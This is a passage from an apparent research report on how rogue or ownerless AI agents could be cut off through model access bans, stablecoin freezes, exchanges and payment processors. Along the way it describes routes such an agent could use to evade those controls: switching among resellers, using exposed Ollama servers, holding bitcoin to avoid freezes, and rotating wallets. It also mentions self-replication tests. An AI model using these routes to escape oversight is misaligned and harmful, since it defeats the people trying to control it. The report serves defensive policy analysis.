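Leaked keys often work for a long time before anyone revokes them. GitGuardian, a company that looks for passwords and keys in public code, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid ones it had found in 2022 still worked. That figure covers every kind of credential, but KrebsOnSecurity reported a case involving AI models. An employee of the AI company xAI published a key to some of its unreleased models, and the key still worked almost two months after GitGuardian warned the employee. A key in active use, like the one the criminals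 held for three weeks, is probably easier to notice than a forgotten one, because somebody eventually receives a large bill.

Thieves also sell access to others. Pillar Security, an AI security company, reported in January 2026 on a campaign that searched for poorly protected model servers and resold access to them through an online marketplace. The company recorded about 35,000 attack sessions against decoys it had set up. That number counts only attempts on the decoys, so it doesn't measure how many real servers the campaign took over or how many buyers it had. A person or an AI agent with cryptocurrency might use such a marketplace to buy inference that no model company agreed to sell.

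In July 2024 Microsoft found that a similar business was using API keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The group had built software that used the keys, and sold other people the means to generate images that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft revoked the group's access, sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and got a court order to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

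Revoking the keys took much less time than the lawsuit, but it only disabled the keys that Microsoft knew about. The lawsuit targeted the people who would otherwise have found more. A similar lawsuit could help indirectly against an agent by shutting down the service that sells it access.

### Services that resell many models

Some resellers operate openly and with the model companies' permission. One account with such a reseller gives a customer access to models from dozens of companies. Qu and colleagues list AI/ML API and OpenRouter as resellers that accept cryptocurrency. If one model company bans an agent that has such an account, the agent can switch to another company's models.

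The model's maker sees the text of each request, but the request normally arrives under the reseller's account. The maker can still use a classifier to refuse dangerous content without identifying the customer. To cut off one customer, it usually needs the reseller's help. Otherwise it can close the reseller's account, which would cut off every other customer too. Conway Research is one such reseller. If Anthropic or OpenAI closed its account, every automaton would lose that company's models at once.

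Some business customers also have agreements under which the model company keeps no copy of their requests. This protects confidential work but leaves investigators with little to examine. When Anthropic banned the platform for life scientists, the platform's users kept using Claude through partners with such agreements.

A model's maker can require end customers to deal with it directly. For a time in 2025, OpenRouter offered OpenAI's o3 model only to people who supplied a key from their own OpenAI account, so OpenAI could check or ban them itself. This works for a model that customers can't get elsewhere. If a cheaper model did the job, the requirement would only push an agent towards that one.

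Unauthorized resellers are easier to ban but harder to keep out. When Anthropic closed one reseller's account, more than a dozen unrelated customers lost access at once. They had sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. A reseller's customer can be cut off without having done anything to attract attention, and may not know why.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An agent that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one in two ways. It can buy inference from a company that hosts the model, or it can rent chips and run the model itself. A hosting company can refuse to serve the agent, but several companies often host the same model.

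Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and the gap was still a matter of months in late 2026. An agent's survival depends less on this gap than on whether the open model is good enough to earn its costs. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggested that only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents when it was published, but that open ones would probably follow. Two months later, a fairly small open model copied itself in Palisade Research's tests.

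Account bans might slow the improvement of the open-weight models that agents can fall back on, if the bans stop developers from collecting a provider's answers to use as training data. Anthropic states that Alibaba used answers it collected from Claude to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Bans would still leave Alibaba with other ways to train its models.

The chips are the larger problem. The best agents use very large models. *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) says that models able to automate software development have trillions of parameters. The table gives the cost of running models of different sizes on H100 chips, at two bytes per parameter and the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier. The chip counts include some spare memory for the agent's current work, and the larger counts are multiples of eight because hosts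 usually rent out these chips in machines of eight.

| Model | Memory for the parameters | Chips | Cost per hour | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 1 | $2 | $48 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 244 GB | 4 | $8 | $192 |
| 400 billion parameters | 800 GB | 16 | $32 | $768 |
| One trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 32 | $64 | $1,536 |

Compression lowers these costs. At half a byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on eight chips, which cost $384 a day. Compressing a model this much usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

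Running even the smallest model in the table costs twice as much per day as the $24 of inference in the earlier budget. A company that sells inference can spread the cost of its chips over many customers, but an agent that runs its own model pays for its chips even while it waits for a web page to load. The blog-writing agent's $28.57 a day wouldn't cover one chip. The original Spore.fun agent's $114,072 would cover one chip for about six and a half years, but the 32 chips needed for the largest model for only 74 days.

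A group of agents could share the cost, but they would all depend on one host. If 60 copies used the same 32 chips, and the chips could keep up with them, each copy would pay $25.60 a day, close to the price of buying inference.

An agent might also use a model on somebody else's machine. In January 2026, the research team SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a popular program for open-weight models. They found the machines in 130 countries over 293 days, so fewer would have been reachable at any one time. Many were on home internet connections, and nearly half advertised a model that could use tools.

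Most such machines can run only fairly small models, and any of them may become unavailable when its owner turns it off or corrects the settings. An agent would have trouble earning a steady income with them. But an agent that had lost its regular model might need one of these machines for only a few minutes, to read the error message and sign up with another seller. No model company can cut off the agent's access to these machines, and their owners may not know that strangers can use them.

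## Freezing an agent's stablecoins

An agent that loses its server or model can pay for a replacement as long as it can still spend its money. If that money is in USDT or USDC, the token's issuer (Tether for USDT, Circle for USDC) can freeze it. The two companies have frozen thousands of addresses, typically during investigations of fraud, theft or money laundering. But the average frozen address held hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an agent may hold a few hundred.

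### From request to frozen address

A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, keeps a stablecoin's balances and carries out transfers. The contracts for USDT and USDC also contain a blacklist that only the issuer can change. A freeze goes like this:

1. The issuer receives a court order, a sanctions notice or a police request, or decides for itself that an address is suspicious.
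2. Staff at the issuer review the case and approve the freeze. At Tether, more than one person has to sign.
3. The issuer sends the contract a transaction that adds the address to the blacklist.
4. Once the network has processed that transaction, every attempt to send the token from the address fails.

A frozen agent still has its key and can see its tokens, but it can't spend them. It can still spend other coins at the same address, such as ether. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by AMLBot, which sells compliance services, explains that the USDC contract checks the recipient as well as the sender. Customers therefore can't send USDC to the frozen address either. The issuer has to blacklist an address separately on each blockchain that carries the token, and *Onchain enforcement* (Monteoliva, 2025) found almost no address frozen on more than one. Monteoliva runs Range, which sells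 wallet-screening tools.

Frozen tokens can stay where they are indefinitely, or the issuer can release them by taking the address off the blacklist. Tether can also destroy them and issue the same amount to a victim or a government. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company that also sells compliance tools, Tether will freeze an address without a court order but usually needs one before it hands the money to the authorities. In 2025 Tether destroyed $698 million of USDT on Ethereum and Tron, the two networks with the most USDT. BlockSec compares this with the $1.26 billion Tether froze that year and concludes that over half of frozen USDT is eventually destroyed. The comparison is imprecise because Tether may have frozen some of the destroyed tokens in earlier years.

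### What a freeze does to a running agent

After a freeze, the agent can keep running on its server until the rental ends and use any inference it has already paid for. The agent in the earlier budget spends $26.40 a day on model calls, including repeats, so a prepaid balance of $5 would last about four and a half hours and one of $50 nearly two days. In that time it could create a new wallet and ask its customers to pay there.

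An agent that buys everything over x402 may have no money besides stablecoins, since it needs no ether for network fees. If it can't pay for its next model call, it can't do the work that would earn more money, and it stops until someone else pays.

Even an agent that recovers has lost its savings. The blog-writing agent would need about eight months to replace $200.

### How Tether and Circle differ

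Tether freezes addresses far more readily than Circle does. Its terms of service, as quoted by AMLBot, allow a freeze whenever Tether "in its sole discretion, determines it is prudent". BlockSec reports that a verified request from a police agency is enough, and that in urgent cases Tether has acted on an informal email and collected the paperwork later. Over three years, Tether processed more than 900 such requests, about half of them from American agencies. Since December 2023, its policy has also been to freeze addresses on the US sanctions list without waiting for a request.

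Circle's policy allows a freeze only to protect the security of the network or to comply with a law, regulation or court order. AMLBot says Circle acts only on judicial orders and sanctions, although one of AMLBot's own examples, a $100,000 freeze in July 2020, followed a request from law enforcement. Circle doesn't destroy and reissue frozen tokens. Monteoliva heard from zeroShadow, a firm that traces stolen cryptocurrency, that police generally avoid asking Circle for temporary freezes because victims gain nothing from them.

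From 2023 to 2025, AMLBot counted 7,268 blacklisted USDT addresses holding $3.29 billion and 372 USDC addresses holding $109 million. Tether had frozen about 20 times as many addresses as Circle, the issuer of USDC, and about 30 times as much money.

Most x402 payments are in USDC, so an agent is likely to hold the token whose issuer intervenes less. AMLBot and BlockSec counted freezes on Ethereum and Tron, but most x402 traffic runs on Base. Circle's policy covers every network that carries USDC, so Circle could freeze an agent's USDC on Base, though these counts don't show how often the company does so there.

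### What the law requires of issuers

Issuers built the freeze function before any American statute specifically required it. The GENIUS Act, enacted in July 2025, requires it from January 18, 2027. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), an issuer must be able to "block, freeze, and reject" transactions that violate federal or state law, and must have the technology to comply with any lawful order.

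In April 2026, two parts of the Treasury, FinCEN and OFAC (which administers US sanctions), proposed a rule that sets out the details. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) would extend both duties to the secondary market, meaning transfers between people who have no dealings with the issuer. An agent that pays for a server from its own wallet is part of that market. The order must identify the tokens or the account with "reasonable particularity", and FinCEN treats a wallet address as an account. A federal court could therefore order Circle to freeze an agent's money without anyone knowing the agent's owner, host or model.

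However, the issuer wouldn't have to search for such an agent. The proposal doesn't require it to judge whether a transaction is illegal, or to freeze anything unless a law or order obliges it to. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that issuers wouldn't have to report suspicious transfers on the secondary market. A further proposal in June 2026 limited identity checks to the issuer's direct customers, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*. The agencies considered it infeasible to check everyone who holds the token.

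Sanctions are stricter because an issuer can be liable for dealing with a sanctioned person even if it didn't know, so it has a strong reason to search for listed addresses. If OFAC listed an agent's operator and published the agent's address, the issuer would have to act even if the wallet held very little. Listing a program that nobody operates is harder, as the mixer Tornado Cash showed.

The rule could narrow the gap between the two companies by requiring issuers to be able to comply when federal courts order them to destroy tokens and reissue them to a government wallet. FinCEN and OFAC note that courts order this fairly often. Circle doesn't now offer this capability and would have to add it. BlockSec says that Tether, which is based abroad, will have to register with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, and show that it can obey American orders.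 BlockSec puts the deadline for full compliance at mid-2028.

The OCC finished its main rule under the GENIUS Act in October 2026. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the rule covers reserves, redemption and risk management, and applies to foreign issuers. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, so the act may take effect before issuers have final rules on freezing stablecoins.

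The European Union's crypto law, MiCA, requires stablecoin issuers to keep full reserves, undergo audits and guard against money laundering, as Juvinski, Li and Brini (2026) summarize in *StableAML*. Unlike the American act, MiCA doesn't explicitly require a freeze function, but EU sanctions law requires companies to freeze the funds of sanctioned people.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. Its March 2026 *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* recommends requiring issuers to be able to freeze, destroy or withdraw tokens already in circulation. Several jurisdictions already make issuers build such controls into their contracts, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF targeted report on stablecoins and unhosted wallets* (2026). But according to CMS's *FATF* (2026), these recommendations are good practices, and the FATF's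 binding standards don't require countries to regulate stablecoins beyond their existing rules for crypto companies.

The FATF also suggests allow-listing where appropriate, which would affect agents much more than any blacklist. The contract would then process transfers only between addresses approved in advance. An agent could still create a wallet in moments, but the wallet couldn't receive any tokens until it was on the list. The drawback is that every ordinary holder would need approval too.

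### How much money leaves before the freeze

Each freeze is a public transaction on the blockchain, so anyone can count freezes and look up what an address held at the time. AMLBot, BlockSec and Range profit when customers worry about freezes or doubt that issuers catch enough, which is a reason to be wary of their interpretations. Their raw counts are easier to trust because others can repeat the counting.

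BlockSec's *Following the Frozen* (2025) examined 151 USDT addresses that Tether blacklisted between June 13 and June 30, 2025. These addresses had received $808 million in total, of which $721 million had left before the freeze. Tether froze the remaining $86 million, or about 11%. About 54% of the addresses had already sent out at least 90% of what they had received.

Some of the owners of those addresses may not have expected the freeze, since money also leaves an address in the normal course of business. The blog-writing agent spends 97% of what it earns, so BlockSec's measure would count it as having moved its money out in time even if it had only paid its bills.

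*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an academic paper, looks more closely at timing. The researchers collected every USDT and USDC freeze on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They excluded addresses that the issuer later released or had frozen only to recover lost tokens, and addresses that had never held the token. They also excluded shared services, such as exchange deposit addresses, because nobody could tell who had decided to make a given transfer. The table compares their results with the companies' counts.

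| Count | Token, network and period | Frozen addresses | Empty when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSec | USDT on Ethereum and Tron, 2025 | 4,163 | 34% |
| BlockSec | USDT on Ethereum and Tron, June 13–30, 2025 | 151 | 10% |
| Wu and colleagues | USDT on Ethereum, 2017–2025 | 1,990 | 7.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | USDC on Ethereum, 2017–2025 | 123 | 18.7% |
| Monteoliva | Several stablecoins and networks, to late 2025 | More than 8,000 | More than 6,000 addresses |

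The exclusions partly explain why Wu and colleagues found fewer empty addresses. They also didn't study Tron, where most of BlockSec's addresses were. Monteoliva's figure is hard to accept because the same article says 7,107 addresses have frozen assets. If more than 6,000 others were empty, the total would be over 13,000.

Part of the problem is that Tether's signers approve a freeze on the blockchain in separate steps, so the target's address can become public before the freeze takes effect. BlockSec puts the delay on Tron at up to 44 minutes. In an earlier study, AMLBot estimated that owners had moved about $78 million during such delays since 2017. Tether replied that requiring several approvals prevents one person from freezing an address alone. Wu and colleagues add that the freeze is an ordinary transaction, so the network may process the owner's transfer first.

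These delays account for a small part of the loss. The $78 million equals about 2% of the USDT that AMLBot counted as frozen from 2023 to 2025, though the two figures cover different periods. Wu and colleagues found only nine cases in which an owner moved a substantial sum in the last four minutes before a freeze, with a median of $3.8 million. Far more money left between one day and three months before a freeze, when the owners may have sensed trouble or just been spending it.

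An agent could react to a warning faster than a person, at any hour. But the record suggests that most of the money moves out of issuers' reach before they have identified the address, and carrying out the freeze faster wouldn't prevent that. Tether acts fairly soon after the authorities publish an address. BlockSec looked at 76 addresses in Israeli orders against terrorist financing and found that Tether had frozen 17 before publication and took 2.1 days on average to freeze the rest. An agent with the budget described earlier would spend about $58 in that time.

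### Would an issuer freeze a few hundred dollars?

AMLBot's totals work out at about $453,000 per frozen USDT address and $293,000 per USDC address. An agent with $300 has about a thousandth of either. It would be easy to conclude that issuers don't bother with sums this small, but a few very large balances dominate the averages. BlockSec's breakdown for 2025, which covers 4,113 of the 4,163 addresses, gives a better picture:

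| USDT balance when frozen | Addresses | Total frozen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,404 | $0 | $0 |
| Up to $1,000 | 437 | $60,703 | $139 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 330 | $1.57 million | $4,800 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 813 | $35.66 million | $43,900 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 854 | $273.87 million | $320,700 |
| Over $1 million | 275 | $944.89 million | $3.4 million |

The median frozen address held between $1,000 and $10,000. Tether froze balances of up to $1,000 more than once a day, so it evidently has no minimum balance for a freeze. An agent might hold about that much.

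Most of these small balances were probably the remains of larger ones. BlockSec thinks Tether freezes empty and nearly empty addresses because they are part of an investigation and someone might use them again. If a fraud ring passes $2 million through an address and leaves $139 behind, the police pursue the $2 million. The table therefore doesn't show that anyone would investigate an address that never held more than $300.

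There is hardly any record of Circle freezing small USDC balances. Of the 123 addresses that Wu and colleagues kept in their data, 23 were empty and seven held less than $1,000. Seven cases up to August 2025 give little reason to expect Circle to freeze agents' USDC routinely.

Adding another address to a blacklist takes the issuer very little effort. Monteoliva found that Tether blacklisted more than 800 addresses on Tron in a single day in mid-2025. Finding the address and giving the issuer a reason to act is harder, and takes about as much work for $300 as for $300,000. Investigators also have many larger targets. Juvinski and colleagues identified 363,887 malicious or suspicious addresses among the 55 million that had used USDT or USDC on Ethereum. Over nearly the same period, Wu and colleagues counted 2,759 frozen addresses on that network, before any exclusions, equivalent to less than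 1% of the suspicious total. Some labels may be wrong, but the difference suggests that issuers leave most suspicious wallets alone.

Software that detects money laundering may not identify an agent either. Launderers tend to move large sums quickly through many wallets, whereas an agent like the one in the example makes about a thousand tiny purchases a day. The software might not be able to distinguish it from any other x402 customer.

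Police might still request a freeze if the agent was doing serious harm, such as attacking hospitals. Cutting off its last $200 could then be worth weeks of work, because the aim would be to stop the attacks rather than recover the money. Tether could act on the request alone. Circle would probably want a legal order, which a prosecutor could seek if the agent's money came from a crime.

A wallet shared by many copies is also a larger target. A thousand copies with $300 each would have $300,000 at one address, slightly more than the average frozen USDC balance. If each had its own wallet, investigators would have to find a thousand addresses.

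The case for a freeze is weakest when an agent keeps running after its owner has lost interest but harms nobody. The agent may be breaking no law, and under the proposed American rule the stablecoin's issuer would have no duty to act. Tether's terms might still permit a freeze, but Circle's policy, as AMLBot describes it, would allow one only if a court or a new law gave grounds for it.

### Wrongful freezes

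Tether gives no warning before a freeze and offers no appeal beforehand, according to BlockSec. The owner usually finds out when a transfer fails, but can contest the freeze in court. In April 2025, Tether froze about $44.7 million at the request of Bulgarian police, and Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued for the money or damages. Riverstone argues that the police should have gone through the formal procedure for international legal assistance. AMLBot described the case before it had an outcome, so its account doesn't show whether the freeze was wrongful.

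EMM Legal, a law firm that takes on such cases, says in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* that an innocent owner must find out who asked for the freeze, document where the money came from, and persuade Tether or the investigating agency. A court can order Tether not to destroy the tokens, but only if the owner applies in time. Once the tokens are destroyed, the owner can only claim compensation, which is harder to win.

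Monteoliva counted 760 releases by Tether, equal to about 9% of the addresses it had frozen. Circle's rate on Ethereum appears to be higher. Wu and colleagues removed 102 of their 341 USDC addresses, or 30%, apparently because Circle had lifted the freeze. EMM Legal states that only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever come off the list, but it seems to have misread BlockSec's figure, which covers only addresses that Tether both froze and released in 2025. Tether released another 231 that year that it had frozen earlier.

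A low release rate could mean that issuers make few mistakes or that owners seldom get them corrected. Monteoliva found no standard appeals process and no public explanation for any release, so outsiders can't tell which. Some releases may not be corrections at all, since police sometimes have an address unfrozen so they can seize the money.

Small freezes would be the hardest to correct. If Tether wrongly froze $300 held by a harmless business agent, an hour of a lawyer's time could cost the owner more than that. The agent has no legal standing to complain itself. Issuers could therefore make many such mistakes without being sued, and the mistakes would barely show up in the published figures.

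Automation would make the mistakes more common. Juvinski and colleagues cite research showing that more than 95% of the alerts from conventional rule-based systems are false alarms. At that rate, if an issuer froze every wallet that such a system flagged as possibly belonging to a rogue agent, about 19 in 20 would belong to someone else. A person has to review the alerts, which is part of why a $300 freeze is expensive.

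Freezing one address does less damage than pausing an application or halting a whole network. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 705 thefts and failures on blockchains, including some where the operators took one of these three steps. Narrow measures contained the losses at least as well as broad ones and were typically slightly faster. Elem and Talmon also describe a trade-off between speed and accountability. A few people with keys, as at Tether, can act quickly, but everyone else has to trust their judgment. A committee or a public vote is easier to hold to account but may be too slow to catch money that is already moving.

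### Coins that nobody can freeze

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, but the people who run a network can occasionally agree to block an address. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had working freeze functions and another 19 could add one with fairly small changes. In 2025 the operators of one such network, Sui, froze $162 million after a theft from the trading service Cetus. Operators have used these powers mainly after very large thefts, and they probably wouldn't coordinate to block an agent holding $300.

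Some stablecoins have no central issuer and rely on other cryptocurrency as collateral and on software to keep their price near a dollar. Their collateral may still include USDC, which Circle can freeze. But freezing that collateral to stop one agent would affect everyone else who holds the coin.

An agent can pay its bills in coins that no issuer can freeze only if its suppliers accept them. Some hosting companies have accepted bitcoin for years, but the automated services described earlier mostly charge in USDC. Nobody seems to have counted how many hosts and model sellers accept unfreezable coins, so it's impossible to say how easily an agent could do without stablecoins.

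Criminals have more to fear from a freeze than most agents do, yet stablecoins made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by value in 2025, according to a Chainalysis figure that BlockSec cites. This gives some indication of how attractive stablecoins are. Freezes do change how criminals use them, though. Juvinski and colleagues describe research that found criminals turned to automated swap services and to bridges, which move value between blockchains, after enforcement increased.

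An agent could do the same by saving in bitcoin and converting it to USDC as its bills came due. An issuer would then have little to freeze, but the agent would lose money if bitcoin's price fell and would pay a fee on each conversion. At an assumed fee of 0.5%, converting $27.73 a day would cost about 14 cents, a sixth of the blog-writing agent's profit. The agent would also need someone to exchange the coins, and if that was a company, it could refuse.

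## Exchanges, wallet companies and payment processors

Most governments require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, which makes them a good place to catch ransomware gangs. But an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on servers and inference may never use an exchange. Its money still passes through other companies, such as its suppliers' payment processors and the firms that run its wallet or settle its x402 payments.

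### What an exchange can see and stop

Regulated exchanges normally require a customer to give a name, address and date of birth and photograph an identity document before opening an account. As with hosts, the owner can pass this check on the agent's behalf. If the owner then buys USDC at the exchange and sends it to the agent's wallet, an investigator who knows the wallet's address can trace the transfer back to the exchange on the public blockchain and get the owner's name with a legal order. That name may be the most useful thing an exchange can provide against an agent, as long as the owner can still stop the agent.

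Exchanges also screen addresses, a practice the industry calls "know your transaction", or KYT. Software checks the address at the other end of a deposit or withdrawal against a database of addresses linked to thieves, scams and sanctioned people. It may also check whether the coins came from such an address a few transfers earlier. Juvinski and colleagues took the labels for their database from security firms, the US sanctions list and reports on Etherscan, a site for browsing the Ethereum blockchain. An agent gets a label only after somebody has reported it, and a new wallet has no history to check.

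Wallet labels also change. Range's *Agentic Payments Compliance* explains that US sanctions on a company cover every wallet it owns, including wallets linked to it months later. A wallet that passed screening in January may therefore be off limits by March. Range sells screening tools, but it is right that checking an address once isn't enough.

The "travel rule" requires a company that sends cryptocurrency for a customer to give the receiving company identifying details, usually the sender's name, wallet address, and physical address or identity number, along with the recipient's name. The FATF extended this banking rule to crypto companies in 2019. The rule depends on having a company at each end of the transfer. When an agent pays a vendor from its own self-custodial wallet, no company holds the sender's details to pass on.

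Exchanges must also report suspicious activity to the authorities. In the United States, they generally have 30 days after noticing the activity to file a report, and they aren't allowed to tell the customer about it. A report gives investigators a lead, which they might not follow up for months, but it doesn't stop the payment.

The table applies these checks to the agent in the earlier budget, which spends $27.73 a day, or $832 in 30 days.

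| Check | Usual threshold | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Every new account | Stops the agent from signing up alone, but not its owner |
| Address screening | Deposits and withdrawals of any size | None, unless somebody has flagged its address or the source of its money |
| Travel rule, FATF standard | $1,000 | A transfer of a whole month's budget falls below it |
| Travel rule, United States | $3,000 | A transfer of 108 days' budget falls below it |
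| Suspicious-activity report, United States | $2,000, and a reason for suspicion | Related transfers add up to this after 73 days |

The European Union's rules cover transfers of any size between crypto companies. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodial wallet, the company must also check whether the customer controls that wallet. This check could bring an agent's wallet to an exchange's attention, but only if the owner sent the agent more than a month's budget in one transfer.

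These rules don't suit frequent small payments. Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, that agents' payments fall below nearly every limit on value but exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments. Lowering the value limits would catch huge numbers of ordinary customers, and limiting the number of payments would flag any busy program.

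Some exchanges also let through money they should have stopped. TRM Labs says the exchange CoinEx processed $3.84 billion in Iran-linked flows, according to NewsBTC's *TRM Labs Says CoinEx Processed $3.84 Billion In Iran-Linked Crypto Flows* (2026). An exchange that can miss or ignore billions of dollars linked to a heavily sanctioned country is unlikely to notice an agent with a few hundred dollars.

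### Garantex and Grinex

Garantex, a Russian exchange founded in 2019, had little interest in stopping criminals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, saying that more than $100 million of its transactions involved criminals and darknet markets, including nearly $6 million linked to the ransomware gang Conti.

Garantex stayed open for almost three more years. According to the US Justice Department, it moved its operating wallets to new addresses every day to make it harder for American exchanges to identify and block them. An agent can create new addresses just as easily, but it has to tell its paying customers where to send money after each change.

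In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's domains and servers. The United States froze more than $26 million and charged two of the exchange's administrators. Tether separately froze about $28 million of USDT in Garantex's wallets, and Garantex suspended its services. The Justice Department said Garantex had processed at least $96 billion in transactions since April 2019.

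Grinex, a successor operating from Kyrgyzstan, was soon serving Garantex's customers. It credited some of them with A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the rouble, in place of their stranded balances. The *Financial Times* reported that A7A5 transfers on Grinex reached $9.3 billion within four months of the token's launch.

| Exchange | Period | Reported volume | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garantex | April 2019 to March 2025 | At least $96 billion | About $1.35 billion |
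| Grinex | First four months of A7A5 | $9.3 billion | About $2.3 billion |

The higher monthly figure doesn't mean that Grinex did more business. The Garantex total covers all its cryptocurrency transactions over six years, including the early period when it was small, while the Grinex figure covers a single token that a few large holders could have passed back and forth. But the figures suggest that much of the trade continued after the seizure.

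The Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, five months after the raid on Garantex. In April 2026, Grinex suspended operations after a theft of about $13 million, which it blamed on foreign intelligence services. Mainstream exchanges have also become harder for Russians to use. KuCoin stopped serving users in Russia and Belarus in October 2026, the third major exchange to announce such restrictions that month, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). Exchanges can exclude a whole country because they ask customers where they live, so a country ban would block an AI agent only if its owner lived there.

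Garantex's customers could accept A7A5 because they ultimately wanted roubles. The token would be useless to an agent unless the agent could spend it on servers and inference, or find someone to swap it for USDC. The move to Grinex is therefore good evidence that a banned exchange can come back, but weaker evidence that an agent could still use its money after it was moved into a new token.

### Cashing out and spending directly

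A ransomware gang collects cryptocurrency, but its members have to pay for flats, cars and food. Few landlords take bitcoin, so the gang eventually has to convert most of the money into roubles or dollars. It usually does this through an exchange, and it can avoid the strict exchanges only by finding another lax one like Garantex. The gang may rent its servers directly with cryptocurrency, but servers are a small part of what its members want to buy.

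An agent can use USDC to buy everything in its $27.73 daily budget, which covers the server, model calls and data. It has no rent or groceries to pay for, so it could run for years without converting any USDC into ordinary money. The checks at exchanges would then never apply to it.

However, the company that sells the agent a server pays its staff and electricity bills in ordinary money. The company, rather than the agent, therefore has to convert the USDC or hire a processor to do so.

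An exchange learns much less about an agent from the host's account. Suppose a host takes in $50,000 of USDC a month and sells it through its exchange account. An agent's $9.99 rent makes up 0.02% of that. The exchange knows the host's name and sees a legitimate business depositing its revenue. Even if somebody had flagged the agent's wallet, the exchange would have little reason to refuse the host's money over such a small share.

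Sometimes an agent instead needs an exchange to turn dollars into cryptocurrency. The blog-writing agent described earlier earned its money through a platform. Platforms usually pay into a bank account, so somebody with an account would have to receive the dollars and buy stablecoin with them. An agent doesn't need such a person if its customers pay in USDC or if it can draw on a large balance, as the original Spore.fun agent could. Exchanges therefore have the most power over agents that do ordinary work for ordinary customers, and those are probably the least alarming ones.

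### The processors behind hosts and model sellers

Many sellers have another company handle cryptocurrency payments, as Cloudflare does with Stripe and OpenRouter with Coinbase. Venice and the server vendor in x402station's directory take x402 payments instead, usually through a facilitator. Some hosts run open-source checkout software themselves and have no processor.

A payment processor's customer is the seller, so it checks the seller most closely. Before opening an account, the processor normally asks who owns the business and what the business sells, and it can refuse whole categories of trade. It knows much less about the buyer. For a stablecoin payment, it may have only the buyer's wallet address, which it can screen much as an exchange would.

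A payment processor that refuses the agent's address blocks only one wallet. It has more leverage over the host, because it can withhold the host's payouts or close its account. The host would probably rather lose one customer who pays $9.99 a month than risk losing all its stablecoin sales. But the processor first has to know that the host is serving the agent, and care enough to act.

Governments may push payment processors to take agent payments seriously. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes of a June 2026 meeting, reports that firms are building payment systems for agents largely outside existing payments regulation. Participants worried that if regulators could reach only financial companies, those companies would bear the whole compliance burden while the underlying technology stayed unregulated. They also expected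 that, in practice, sellers would decide which agents could buy from them.

Some large companies already block other companies' AI agents. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon blocked a shopping agent made by Meta in September 2026 and that JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. Proof, an identity company in Boston, has introduced a protocol called x401 that lets a website ask for evidence of whom an agent represents. The evidence traces back to a government ID and a biometric check, so an agent without an owner couldn't supply it. But x401 stops such an agent only at sellers that ask for this evidence, and a vendor that advertises servers without an account has already chosen not to ask.

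### When banks closed the spammers' accounts

The best evidence for going after processors comes from research on email spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed links in spam that advertised medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. Over three months they gathered nearly a billion web addresses and traced the domains, servers and sales programs behind them. They also placed more than 100 orders with their own payment cards, whose issuer could tell them which bank had processed each sale.

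Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The spammers had many domain sellers and hosts to choose from and could replace one cheaply. Finding another bank willing to take their card payments cost more and took time.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened when companies acted on this. Owners of the copied brands made test purchases, identified the seller's bank and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which pressed the bank to close the account. Sellers of pirated software suffered most. Some could not take card payments for long periods, and some gave up. One participant in the trade complained in an online forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

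Pharmacies held out better, partly because fewer brand owners pursued them persistently. Surviving sellers also learned to turn away orders that looked like test purchases. Closing a seller's account achieved little if nobody checked whether the seller had opened another.

An investigator could map an agent's suppliers more easily than the spammers' banks, because a seller that accepts x402 payments states its receiving address in its reply to any unpaid request. Ling and colleagues sent one such request to each of 910 web hosts in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services, and 474 replied with payment terms.

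Those suppliers would be harder to pressure. Spammers needed Visa because their customers were ordinary shoppers with cards, and the banks obeyed Visa because it could fine them. Agents that buy servers already hold stablecoin, and the seller can receive it without a bank or processor. The seller needs a financial company only when it wants ordinary money, which it can put off for months. The spam studies therefore apply well to sellers like Cloudflare that use a regulated processor, but poorly to a small vendor content to keep its earnings in USDC.

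### Companies that run agents' wallets

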